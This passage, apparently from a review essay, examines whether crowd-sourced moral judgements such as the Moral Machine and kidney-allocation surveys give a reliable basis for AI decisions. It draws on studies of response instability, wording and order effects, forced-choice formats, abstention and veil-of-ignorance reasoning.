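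Response stability overstates how consistent people are. Someone who answers by flipping a coin 20 times will usually give one answer more often than the other, and scores 59% on average. An average of 86% could therefore mean that everyone wavers a little, or that a third of respondents answer at random and the rest never waver. The truth is probably in between, because individual scores in the comparison above had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. It would be 8 to 11 points if everyone wavered equally, and about 20 if a third answered at random and the rest never wavered.

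The 14% instability in the kidney choices is the share of answers that went against a respondent's usual choice, which is a different measure from the 14% who reversed their verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas. Two randomly picked answers from the same person to the same question would differ about a fifth of the time, so the kidney choices were somewhat less stable than those verdicts.

### Slow answers and close calls

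In the kidney studies, unstable answers took longer than stable ones, although the designers of the Moral Machine's voting system had worried about hasty users. When comparing the underweight and obese patients, respondents took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it. The other two hard comparisons in the second study showed the same pattern. When Boerstler and colleagues left out answers that took less than three, six or nine seconds, stability did not rise significantly. Accidental selections don't explain much of the instability either, because respondents in the second study had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

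A better explanation is that the two patients seemed almost equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each respondent gave to each feature, used those weights to give both patients a priority score, and found that answers were less stable when the scores were closer (a correlation of 0.43 on the hard comparisons). The number of facts that differed between the patients had no clear effect. In one of the easy comparisons, the patients differed in all five facts, and people still agreed with themselves 99% of the time.

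The Moral Machine's voting system already assumes that people answer less consistently when two options seem nearly equal to them, but 14 answers per voter are rarely enough to show which dilemmas those are.

A respondent who thinks two patients are equally deserving may also pick either one without contradicting their own views. Boerstler and colleagues accept this, but point out that the patients themselves care who gets the kidney.

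### Do people agree with themselves more than with others?

The six repeated comparisons were only a small part of each session. To use the rest, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session's choices and measured how often two models of the same person picked the same patient across all possible pairs. They compared this with the agreement between models of different people. As a benchmark, they invented a rule that always put the facts in the same order of priority, applied it to the questions respondents had seen, and trained models on its answers.

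| Models compared | Agreement in the first study | Agreement in the second study |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| One person in two different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| The fixed rule applied to two different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The figures are for random forests, models that combine many decision trees. Simpler linear models gave slightly higher agreement throughout, in the same order.

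People agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than with others, which Boerstler and colleagues call surprising. But the comparison is uneven because each model of a single session learned from about 60 choices, while the models of different people learned from all of their sessions. Models with less data make more errors and so disagree more. Even models trained on a fixed rule's choices disagreed on more than 11% of pairs. People's agreement with themselves was seven to nine points lower than the rule's, and this gap is therefore a better measure of how much they changed, though it may be too high if a simple rule is easier to learn than a person's judgement.

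### Four kinds of respondent

These results come from only 71 people. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with 1,410 people recruited through Qualtrics, who had up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. After removing those who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,227 people, and they analysed only the 404 who had completed at least three sessions. These 404 may well have been more conscientious than the people who left.

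Respondents went against their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. Like Boerstler and colleagues, Keswani and colleagues found more instability when the two patients' scores were close. Boerstler and colleagues' result was somewhat circular because they had estimated the scores partly from the repeated answers. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by using only the other comparisons. Respondents who took more facts into account also contradicted themselves more.

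The researchers then split respondents at the median on two measures: how stable their repeated answers were, and how well the models of their different sessions agreed.

| Repeated answers | Models of different sessions | Respondents | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few facts, and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Made a similar shift, but started with a more complex approach |
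| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Weighed many facts in much the same way throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most facts and kept changing their importance |

"Unstable" here means less stable than the median, so half of the respondents would be classed as unstable on each measure no matter how stable the group was overall.

Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict respondents' choices. With a separate neural network for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. With one language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but this model made more errors for every group. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict a choice that the person makes differently each time. For the least stable group, models trained on one session tended to become less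 accurate as more questions passed.

### A change of mind or noise

Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as those from experience and reflection, from arbitrary ones, such as those due to tiredness or wandering attention. They think a system should follow legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones.

Fatigue and learning can change people's answers in the same way. A respondent might weigh all eight facts in the first session and, by the fourth, consider only how many years of life each patient would gain. She may be tired and looking for an easy way through the questions, in which case her first answers are closer to her considered judgement, and a designer would need to train the system on those. Or she may have learned from experience that years of life are what matter to her, in which case her last answers are closer, and the designer would need to use those instead.

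The order of someone's answers can help show whether they made a lasting change or wavered at random. Someone who chooses patient A in five sessions and then patient B in the next five has a response stability of 50%, the same as someone who alternates. Coin flips would produce such a clean switch in only about one of every 500 sets of ten, so researchers can usually tell a lasting change from random wavering. Converse used a third round of questions for this purpose, as did Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong. But a lasting change can come from reflection or fatigue, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to know people's reasons, for example from interviews, as well as their choices.

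Stable answers are not necessarily careful either. Keswani and colleagues asked respondents who had finished all five sessions how much each fact had influenced them. Those with stable answers showed the biggest gaps between what they said and how they had actually chosen, probably because they used few facts but said that many mattered. This is weak evidence, because the difference was only just significant and did not show up in respondents' rankings of the facts or their written explanations. But a Moral Machine visitor who considers only the number of people in each group would also be very consistent, at least when the groups differ in size. A designer who kept only the most stable respondents might therefore select those who used the simplest shortcuts.

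### Choosing the next question

Active learning uses a respondent's earlier answers to choose the next comparison, so that each answer is as informative as possible. This could help make up for having only a few answers from each person, but the most informative comparisons are often the close ones, and people contradict themselves most on those.

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested active learning on simulated respondents who answered up to 50 questions. In some simulations, the weights behind respondents' answers were fixed, but the answers were noisy, especially when two options were close. The better of two active-learning methods still learned the weights faster than random questions did. In other simulations, the weights themselves varied randomly between questions, and active learning had almost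 no advantage.

When there were ten features and respondents changed their values after 20 or 30 questions, active learning often did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, because it had chosen its questions to suit values the respondents no longer held. With five features, the better method usually recovered quickly. The Moral Machine has 23 features, so active learning would be risky there if visitors work out their views as they go along.

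### What the attention checks hide

Both kidney studies excluded sessions in which the respondent failed an attention check, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also excluded people who failed one. The results therefore describe people who were mostly paying attention. People in an unscreened crowd would probably contradict themselves more often. For example, if attentive people contradicted themselves 20% of the time, and the other 30% of the crowd chose between two answers at random, the overall rate would be 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% = 29%.

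Some inattentive respondents would still appear stable. Someone who always clicks on the left looks unstable only if researchers swap the patients' positions when they repeat a question. Someone who considers only one fact about the patients may be stable either way.

### Whether the combined answer moves

The designers' reply is about the crowd's combined answer, but both kidney studies measured individuals' answers. Boerstler and colleagues say they did not assess the stability of the combined judgements. They do argue that instability makes it hard to be sure of a result as close to even as the 52.9% for the underweight patient.

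If 52 people each answered once per occasion and wavered independently at the observed rate, the result would typically move by about four percentage points between occasions, and the other patient would win about a quarter of the time. With 5,000 people, it would move by less than half a point, and the winner would almost never change. Individual contradictions therefore have little effect on a large crowd's result unless many people change in the same direction.

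A simple test is to count how many people switch in each direction. Suppose 400 people answer the same question twice and 80 change sides. If 40 go from A to B and 40 from B to A, the result stays the same. If 55 go from A to B and only 25 from B to A, A loses 7.5 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven about once in a thousand times. Researchers could test the voting system itself by fitting each respondent's weights separately for each session, averaging them into one summary model per session, and counting how often the summary models choose different outcomes. If two models of the same person agree on 80% of cases and the summary models agree on 99%, most of the instability has cancelled out.

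The necessary data already exist. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong have put their data online, and both kidney studies recorded every choice by session. Many of Keswani and colleagues' respondents came to rely more on whichever fact mattered most to them, which gives some reason to expect a shared change. If most people relied on the same fact, its average weight would rise from session to session, but if they relied on different facts, the changes could offset each other.

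No published study of moral dilemmas seems to have tested whether a model trained on different sessions would reach different decisions. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) came close by combining many people's kidney choices in a single model, with each respondent's stability as an extra input. In the larger of two datasets, adding stability raised the best model's accuracy at predicting choices only from 90.88% to 90.92%.

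The best evidence that combined answers are steadier than individual ones comes from health economics. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*, 300 people in Germany and 305 in France chose between descriptions of ill health, then repeated the task four to six weeks later. The Germans made the same choice 80% of the time and the French 71%. Yet the values researchers calculated from the two rounds differed on average by only 0.08 in Germany and 0.05 in France, on a scale where full health is 1. Changes in individual choices had largely cancelled out, as the designers of the voting system would expect, though respondents were judging how bad an illness is and not whom to save.

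*Test-Retest Reliability of Case 1 Best-Worst Scaling* is closer to ethics, and found that people's priorities for the use of AI in healthcare, such as safety and privacy, were reliable over time both in the whole sample and in subgroups. But ranking general aims may be easier than choosing between two patients. *Stability of Stated Preferences* (Luyten, 2023) examined views on who should get priority for vaccines, a choice more like the kidney dilemmas, before and during the first Covid-19 lockdown. A change between those dates would be hard to call an error, because the pandemic gave people new reasons to change their minds.

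Researchers who run the missing test would also need to separate a change in the crowd's values from a change in how noisy its answers are, since noise alone would rarely change which option wins. In *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, Mørkbak and Olsen did this for a product that people could really buy. They compared people's choices and tested for differences in preferences and in error variance.

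## Wording, order and answer-option experiments: errors that lean one way

To look for errors that a question itself causes, researchers write two versions of a dilemma that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter, and randomly assign each respondent to one. Repeating the same question two weeks later can't reveal these errors, because the same words will probably have the same effect.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike in their values, knowledge and carelessness, apart from chance differences that shrink towards zero as the groups grow. If the averages of large groups still differ, the change in the question must be the cause, and averaging has not removed the error. This is the most direct evidence on the claim that noise cancels out. The experiments also set a minimum for the error. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other choose A, the true figure must be at least 10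 percentage points away from one of these results, though the experiment usually can't show which version misled people.

### Saving and killing

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme. That programme got 72% of the choices when the description mentioned lives saved and 22% when it mentioned deaths. These figures are 50 points apart, so at least one was wrong by 25 points or more.

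Most such effects are smaller. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the options either by good outcomes, such as lives saved, or by bad ones, such as lives lost. When different people read the two versions, the groups' averages differed by 0.50 standard deviations. But small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the literature, perhaps because journals had rejected them, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22. On a question that would otherwise divide people evenly, a difference of 0.50 corresponds to about 60% against 40%, and 0.22 to about 54% against 46%.

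The effect was almost exactly as large in person as online, so careless answering on the internet doesn't explain it. However, about 85% of the results came from the disease problem or close variants of it, in which people usually choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Every death in the Moral Machine is certain, so the average effect may not apply there.

Wording also matters in dilemmas without a gamble. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave half their participants dilemmas phrased in terms of killing and the other half the same dilemmas phrased in terms of saving. The wording strongly influenced the answers, and more people agreed to act with the saving wording.

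The choice of moral term seems to matter less. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) asked 740 people on Mechanical Turk to judge the acts in 15 stories, with different people rating how "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy" the acts were. On a nine-point scale, average disapproval ranged only from 5.45 for "blameworthy" to 5.81 for "wrong". For disgusting or victimless acts, the word changed how strongly people disapproved but did not move the average across the scale's midpoint. *It's not right but it's permitted* notes that an emotional tone also has a significant but subtle effect on how wrong people think an act is.

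### What the respondent has just read

In the footbridge variant of the trolley problem, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, describe an experiment by Lanteri and colleagues in which 94% of people found it acceptable to pull the switch when they judged that case first, but only 78% did when they had just judged the footbridge case. Order made little difference to their opinion of pushing the man, which 46% accepted in one order and 48% in the other.

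Wiegmann and colleagues found the same one-way pattern in several earlier studies. People approve less of a normally accepted act when they judge it straight after a similar act that they condemn, but judging the accepted act first does not make them approve more of the condemned one. The effect can be large. In a survey by O'Hara and colleagues, average disapproval of three trolley cases was 3.73 when the switch case came first and 4.90 when the footbridge case came first.

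Randomizing the order reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because only one of the two orders changes the answers. If half of the respondents see each order, support for pulling the switch will average 86%, below the 94% among people who judged it first. A designer could use only each person's first answer, but in the Moral Machine this would mean discarding 12 of every 13 answers and giving up estimates of individual weights. The 78% support among people who saw the footbridge case first may be the better figure, if that case made them notice something about killing that they had overlooked.

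### Professional philosophers

If wording and order mislead people because they have never thought hard about such cases, the effects should be weaker in professional philosophers. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this twice. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups. The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. The principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect was endorsed by 62% after one order and 46% after the other. Designers who write down principles instead of collecting judgements may therefore face the same problem.

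*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports a study of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated pulling the switch in the trolley problem from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The average rating was 3.2 when this case came first and 4.2 when it followed a case in which someone pushed or dropped a person into the trolley's path. Since 4 means neither good nor bad, the order determined whether the average leaned towards approval or disapproval. Philosophers were no less affected than the others.

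Philosophers were no less affected by wording than the other academics on versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half of the participants to reflect, consider other ways of describing each case, and wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took roughly twice as long, but wording and order affected them just as much. The effects were also no weaker among philosophers who said they knew the problems, had expertise in them or had held a stable opinion beforehand. But the 2012 finding about principles did not recur. This time, 59% of philosophers endorsed the principle after one order and 62% after the other.

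A later experiment, reported in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021), tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople, with results slightly more favourable to philosophers. In one story, Carl can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers but towards a fisherman. Participants rated whether he should make the noise, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, depending on the version. The wording significantly influenced only the laypeople, although Wiegmann later accepted that this result might not survive a correction for testing several effects at once. The framing of the disease problem influenced both groups. Across all five stories, the framing effect was somewhat smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

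Some researchers think it is reasonable for people's answers to the disease problem to change with its wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman explain that someone might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The certain programme would then be better in the first version than in the second. They doubt this explanation because the wording had a weaker effect when participants had just seen a similar problem in the opposite wording, although the sentences meant the same as before. But even if the explanation is right, the answers are poor training data. A designer who enters the outcome as exactly 200 survivors will pair it with judgements about a different outcome.

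### Leaving out equal treatment

The Moral Machine gives visitors no way to say that a car should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this matters. They asked people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each of eight features. They randomly assigned 1,129 people to a version where they had to pick one side, for example killing men to save women or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat both groups equally.

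When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was an option. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people, and it was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

These people were paying attention. Bigman and Gray had already excluded 647 others who failed at least one of three attention checks, one of which asked people to set three sliders according to a small arithmetic puzzle. Those who had to pick a side were not simply guessing, either. Because assignment was random, nearly all of them would probably have preferred equal treatment too, and if they had flipped a coin instead, women would have got about 51% of the choices. The forced question turned a slight leaning, which most people did not want a car to act on, into a seven-to-one majority.

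In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that the method can affect the results but objected to the wording of the new answer. Both original answers contained the word "kill", while the new one referred only to treating lives equally. An equally accurate wording, that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", sounds much less attractive.

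Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection in a second study, with 843 Americans, where the third answer said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted to spare people who obey the law over those who break it. Awad and colleagues point out that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points between the studies on half of the questions. The wording may not explain the whole drop, because the first study used Prolific and the second used Mechanical Turk, and respondents were not randomly assigned to a study.

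Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could choose by some other difference between the outcomes. If millions had done this, the data would have shown no preference about age. They also reported unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who adjusted sliders after their 13 dilemmas. One slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors who wanted the two treated equally could move it to the middle.

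The slider answers confirmed strong preferences for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians who cross legally over those who don't. Equal treatment was the most common position for men and women and for fit and unfit people, but visitors had shown only weak preferences on these in the Moral Machine dilemmas. The clear conflict was over social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often chose equal treatment on the slider.

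The sliders are good evidence about status, because visitors went against their own earlier choices, but weaker evidence about age. Each slider started at the site's estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the answers just given, and people who have spent several minutes saving children may want to appear consistent. The two methods disagree about age, and neither establishes what people would want on reflection.

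The result for status is relevant to Procaccia's example of a voting system that kills a homeless person to save someone who isn't homeless. Awad and colleagues suggest that visitors' choices may contain an implicit bias against low-status victims, and that visitors would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it. If so, the decision to kill the homeless person is an error by the visitors' own standard, and many of them make the same error.

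### Flipping a coin

Respondents can also avoid choosing between two people by leaving the decision to chance. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of young dependants. One group of 60 had to choose a patient in each of 15 questions, while another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin".

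The second group used the coin for 275 of its 930 answers (about 30%). The researchers then tested two simple ways of handling these answers, both of which would work if people flipped a coin only when the patients seemed equally deserving. The table gives the combined share of votes for the more popular patient in each question.

| How the votes are counted | Share for the more popular patient |
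|---|---|
| Everyone has to choose | 83.4% |
| Coin allowed, coin answers left out | 88.7% |
| Coin allowed, each coin answer split equally between the patients | 77.3% |

Neither method reproduced the forced result, and the differences were too large to be due to chance. If everyone else votes the same way in both groups, the undecided people who would have used the coin must choose the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose. Their forced answers therefore don't cancel out the way real coin flips would.

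In an example from McElfresh and colleagues, two patients who need a kidney are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the one who drank less when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when they had that option. A system trained on the forced answers would learn that one drink a week should decide who gets a kidney, although most respondents would rather have left it to chance.

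People seem to use the coin for different reasons. In a larger study, with 132 people in each group, McElfresh and colleagues compared several mathematical models of indecision. Some people's answers fitted a model in which they flip a coin when the patients are nearly equal, and others' fitted one in which they flip it when both patients have a strong claim. The researchers suggest that some people chose at random largely to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps to avoid responsibility for it. This is tentative, because they fitted each person's model to only 20 answers and did not ask for reasons. Still, a coin flip may express a belief that chance is fair, a lack of preference, or a wish not to be the one who decides.

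### What better questions can fix

Randomly placing the options on the screen cancels out any preference for one side. Using several wordings also helps, but less completely. If half of the respondents to the disease problem see each version, the certain programme gets about 47%. That figure doesn't depend on which version the designer picked, but it is correct only if the two wordings bias answers equally in opposite directions. Adding more wordings reduces the remaining error if their biases are independent and don't all lean the same way, but adding more respondents doesn't, because everyone who sees the same wording is subject to the same bias. If a typical wording moves the result by 8 percentage points, the average of four wordings will typically be off by 4 points, and the average of 16 by 2, even with a million respondents for each.

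Asking a question in several wordings also shows the designer whether the crowd's answer depends on the wording, which a single wording can't reveal. The designer can be fairly confident that wording didn't decide the result if the same outcome wins every time, but knows not to rely on the crowd for that question if the winner changes.

With an option to abstain or to treat people equally, respondents don't have to state preferences they don't have, but the designer still has to decide how to count abstentions. Excluding them and splitting them equally give different totals, as the kidney votes show, and a car that can't avoid a crash still needs a rule for what to do. Adding options can also change people's judgements. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* tested laypeople and moral philosophers on a version of the footbridge case and found that adding irrelevant options made pushing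 the man seem more acceptable.

No question is neutral, however carefully it is worded, because every description mentions some things and leaves out others. "Treat their lives equally" and "kill them indiscriminately" can describe the same car. A designer who put both phrases in one sentence would still have to decide which came first. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the right way to handle wording effects depends on what the system is for. A system that predicts human judgements has to reproduce these effects, while one meant to make coherent judgements may need to avoid them.

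### Effects too small to change the winner

An effect can be real without changing what a system does. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, used a similar point to defend moral intuitions. She collected experiments on wording and order and compared the percentages of people who made a given judgement under each version. Where the effect was significant, the average difference was about 20 percentage points. She concluded that about 80% of judgements would have been the same under the other version.

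McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups does not show how likely a particular person's judgement is to depend on the wording. If a new wording moves 30 people in a hundred to A and 10 away from it, the difference is 20 percentage points, but 40 people have changed their answer. This is a fair criticism of her conclusion about individuals. But opposite changes cancel in a crowd's combined answer, so the 20-point difference is the figure that matters there.

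Whether a 20-point shift changes the majority answer depends on how evenly people were split. In nine of the 30 significant effects that Demaree-Cotton lists, a judgement had majority support under one version and minority support under the other. Three of the nine come from a single experiment with only 25 people in each order, and two others involve shifts of less than 10 points around an even split. In most of the other 21, the majority gave the same answer under both versions. For example, 88% of people thought it worse to deceive a friend than a stranger when they read about the stranger first, compared with 66% when they read about the friend first. Her list omits the original disease problem, where the majority answer did change, because Tversky and Kahneman asked which programme people favoured, not which was morally right.

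The kidney votes also suggest that many of these effects are harmless. Across the questions combined, the more popular patients kept a large lead under all three ways of counting, though this total could hide a change of winner in a close question.

The Moral Machine's strongest preferences would probably hold under different wording as well. The average effect, before the correction for missing studies, is half a standard deviation. If a different wording moved respondents that far, the share of choices that spare the young over the old would fall from roughly three quarters to about 57%. But a wording that made people care slightly less about age could change the voting system's choice between one child and two adults.

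Leaving out an answer option can have a much larger effect than changing a word. None of the average wording effects above is nearly large enough to overturn the 87.7% majority for saving women, but when Bigman and Gray added equal treatment as an option, almost nobody chose to save women over men.

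## Comparisons with informed and reflective respondents

A respondent can read a dilemma carefully, answer it the same way every time and still lack a fact that would have changed the answer. Researchers can find out how much such ignorance matters by giving some respondents more facts, or more help thinking the dilemma through, and comparing their answers with everyone else's. If the facts move most people the same way, the crowd's first answer contained a shared error, at least when the target is what an informed population would say.

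### Risks instead of certain deaths

Every death in the Moral Machine is certain, whereas people often survive real crashes. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* reports experiments that varied the risk of injury to the driver and to pedestrians. More people wanted the car to save the pedestrians as the pedestrians' risk rose, and many wanted this even when the driver's risk was higher.

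No visitor to the Moral Machine had such information, so its absence may have pushed many answers in the same direction. A passenger with a seat belt and an airbag is usually more likely to survive a crash than a pedestrian in the car's path. Visitors would probably have spared pedestrians more often if they had taken this into account. The site told them that everyone in the car's path would die, so they made no mistake about the dilemma on the screen. The error arises when a designer applies their answers to a crash that people might survive.

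Uncertainty can also make other considerations matter more. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) ran two studies with 1,638 people on driverless cars whose actions had uncertain consequences, with either known or unknown probabilities. They found that people preferred default manoeuvres, such as staying in the lane. The Moral Machine's voting system has no feature for staying or swerving, which may matter much more in real traffic than in dilemmas where every death is certain.

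Most of the ethical decisions a car makes involve small risks, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) used interactive pictures of everyday traffic to ask a representative sample of Germans how a driverless car should drive. Respondents were willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users, and did not simply want to avoid collisions. Surveys that ask people to choose between two certain deaths cannot measure these preferences.

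### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Some knowledge, such as knowing which rule would benefit oneself, makes judgements worse. The philosopher John Rawls therefore imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in it. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) turned this idea into a short exercise and tested its effect on several decisions, including a medical dilemma, a real donation to charity and a policy for driverless cars.

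During the first peak of Covid-19 in the United States, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, applied the exercise to a shortage of ventilators. In the scenario, a hospital has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old patient arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. The control group judged whether the doctor could give it to the younger patient. The other group first imagined having a 50% chance of being either patient, and said what they would want purely out of self-interest. With those odds, a person can expect 7.5 more years of life if the older patient gets the ventilator and 27.5 if the younger one does.

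In a study of 414 people and a repeat with 1,276, the exercise increased support for saving the younger patient. The effect was largest among older participants, who opposed this without the exercise and favoured it afterwards.

Self-interest causes a shared error when most of a crowd has the same interests. The Moral Machine's visitors were mostly young, so self-interest may have strengthened their preference for sparing the young. But older people also came to favour the young after imagining themselves as either patient, so self-interest is unlikely to explain the whole preference.

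The exercise also makes people calculate probabilities and imagine being someone else, and either might have changed their answers. In the 2019 research, Huang and colleagues tested this with 735 people, who considered a car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. One group imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger, which made them equally likely to be any of the ten people. The other group imagined a nine in ten chance. Both groups had to do the same kind of thinking, but the first was more willing to accept a car that sacrifices its passenger. The researchers conclude that impartiality explains the difference.

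It is harder to say whether the exercise corrects an error. It has the form of an order effect, because judging one version of a dilemma changes how people judge the next, as when the footbridge case makes them less willing to pull the switch. We call the footbridge effect a bias and this one an improvement because we think impartiality ought to influence moral judgement. Someone who believes that hospitals must not discriminate by age could object that the exercise assumes years of life are what matter, since participants are asked which policy offers the most of them. Philosophers also disagree about which rules for sharing out health care people would choose behind the veil. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing in the care of newborn babies, notes that many expect the veil to favour the worst off.

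People could also use the veil to choose general principles instead of judging cases. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes a proposal of this kind. One advantage is that the public can examine a principle more easily than a dataset of individual choices.

### Reflection and discussion

Asking people to think harder has less predictable effects. Wording and order still influenced professional philosophers when Schwitzgebel and Cushman told them to reflect. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* describes two studies in which a car had to kill either a pedestrian or its passenger. The researchers assigned some people to answer intuitively and others to deliberate first. In the first study the pedestrian would die if the car kept to its path, and in the second, which had 848 participants, only if the car steered towards the pedestrian.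 About a quarter of people sacrificed the pedestrian in each study. The largest difference between the studies was among neutral observers who deliberated, of whom 38.1% sacrificed the pedestrian in the first and 29.1% in the second. With only about 140 people in each group of the second study, chance may explain much of this difference. But the results give no sign that careful thought makes people ignore which way the car is heading, and many philosophers would say that people shouldn't ignore it.

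A deliberative poll combines reflection with facts and discussion. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. A citizens' panel is similar but has fewer people and usually ends in joint recommendations. If facts and discussion improve people's judgement, the change in the average answer shows how large the initial shared error was. But the change alone can't show whether people learned something or gave in to confident speakers. To separate these effects, organisers could give the briefing material to another random sample that doesn't discuss it.

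Discussion often falls short of this ideal. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) point out in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* that members of hospital ethics committees rarely have time to review all the relevant information, may listen more to some colleagues than to others with equally valid views, and are at risk of groupthink.

### Where the public and the experts disagree

Another way to look for ignorance is to compare the crowd with better-informed people. Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, written by members of the Moral Machine team, compares visitors' choices with the conclusions of the German ethics commission on driverless cars. The visitors and the commission would both sacrifice animals to save people, but they disagree about sparing the young at the expense of the old.

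The disagreement doesn't show that visitors were ignorant, because no crash statistics would settle whether a child should be spared over a pensioner. By contrast, when Americans say that foreign aid is one of the largest items in the federal budget, anyone can look up the figures and correct them.

The commission's advice was not entirely clear either. It recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but prohibited offsetting victims against one another. A car that swerves towards one person to avoid five follows the first rule but arguably breaks the second. The Moral Machine team suggests that policymakers could use public preferences as a tiebreaker in such cases. When experts overrule the public, knowing its preferences helps them prepare for the reaction and explain their decision. The team does not want engineers to build the preferences directly into cars.

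Crowd-sourced answers are easier to defend as advice than as training data. A policymaker can ask why people prefer to save the young, discount that preference or commission a better survey, but a car that runs on the summary model acts on the preference without questioning it.

Experts also disagree with each other. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Krütli and colleagues in which ethicists, health professionals and members of the public preferred significantly different policies for allocating organs. A designer who wanted to measure the public's errors against expert opinion would first have to choose between the ethicists and the health professionals.

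It is also unclear what training would qualify someone to judge. Freedman and colleagues remark that medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for deciding how much it matters that a patient has dependants, such as small children. A doctor can estimate how many years a transplant will add to a patient's life, but whether those years count for more because the patient has children to support is not a medical question. Many kidney specialists seem to agree. In research that Keswani and colleagues summarise, they prioritised patients' health and preferred to leave the social questions to policymakers.

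Moral philosophers have more relevant training, but some of them reach conclusions that hardly anyone else accepts. Some egalitarian philosophers argue that a rescuer who can send a lifeboat either to five people or to one should toss a coin. In the survey behind *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, the overwhelming majority of the public sent it to the five. If these philosophers set the standard, nearly everyone in the crowd was wrong in the same direction. But these philosophers accept that their view is counterintuitive, and other philosophers would side with the public.

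*Goodness behind a wheel* notes that some researchers advocate hybrid methods for driverless cars that combine lay intuitions with expert judgement. For example, experts could supply the facts while the public decides how much each outcome matters.

### Twenty-three people with a stake

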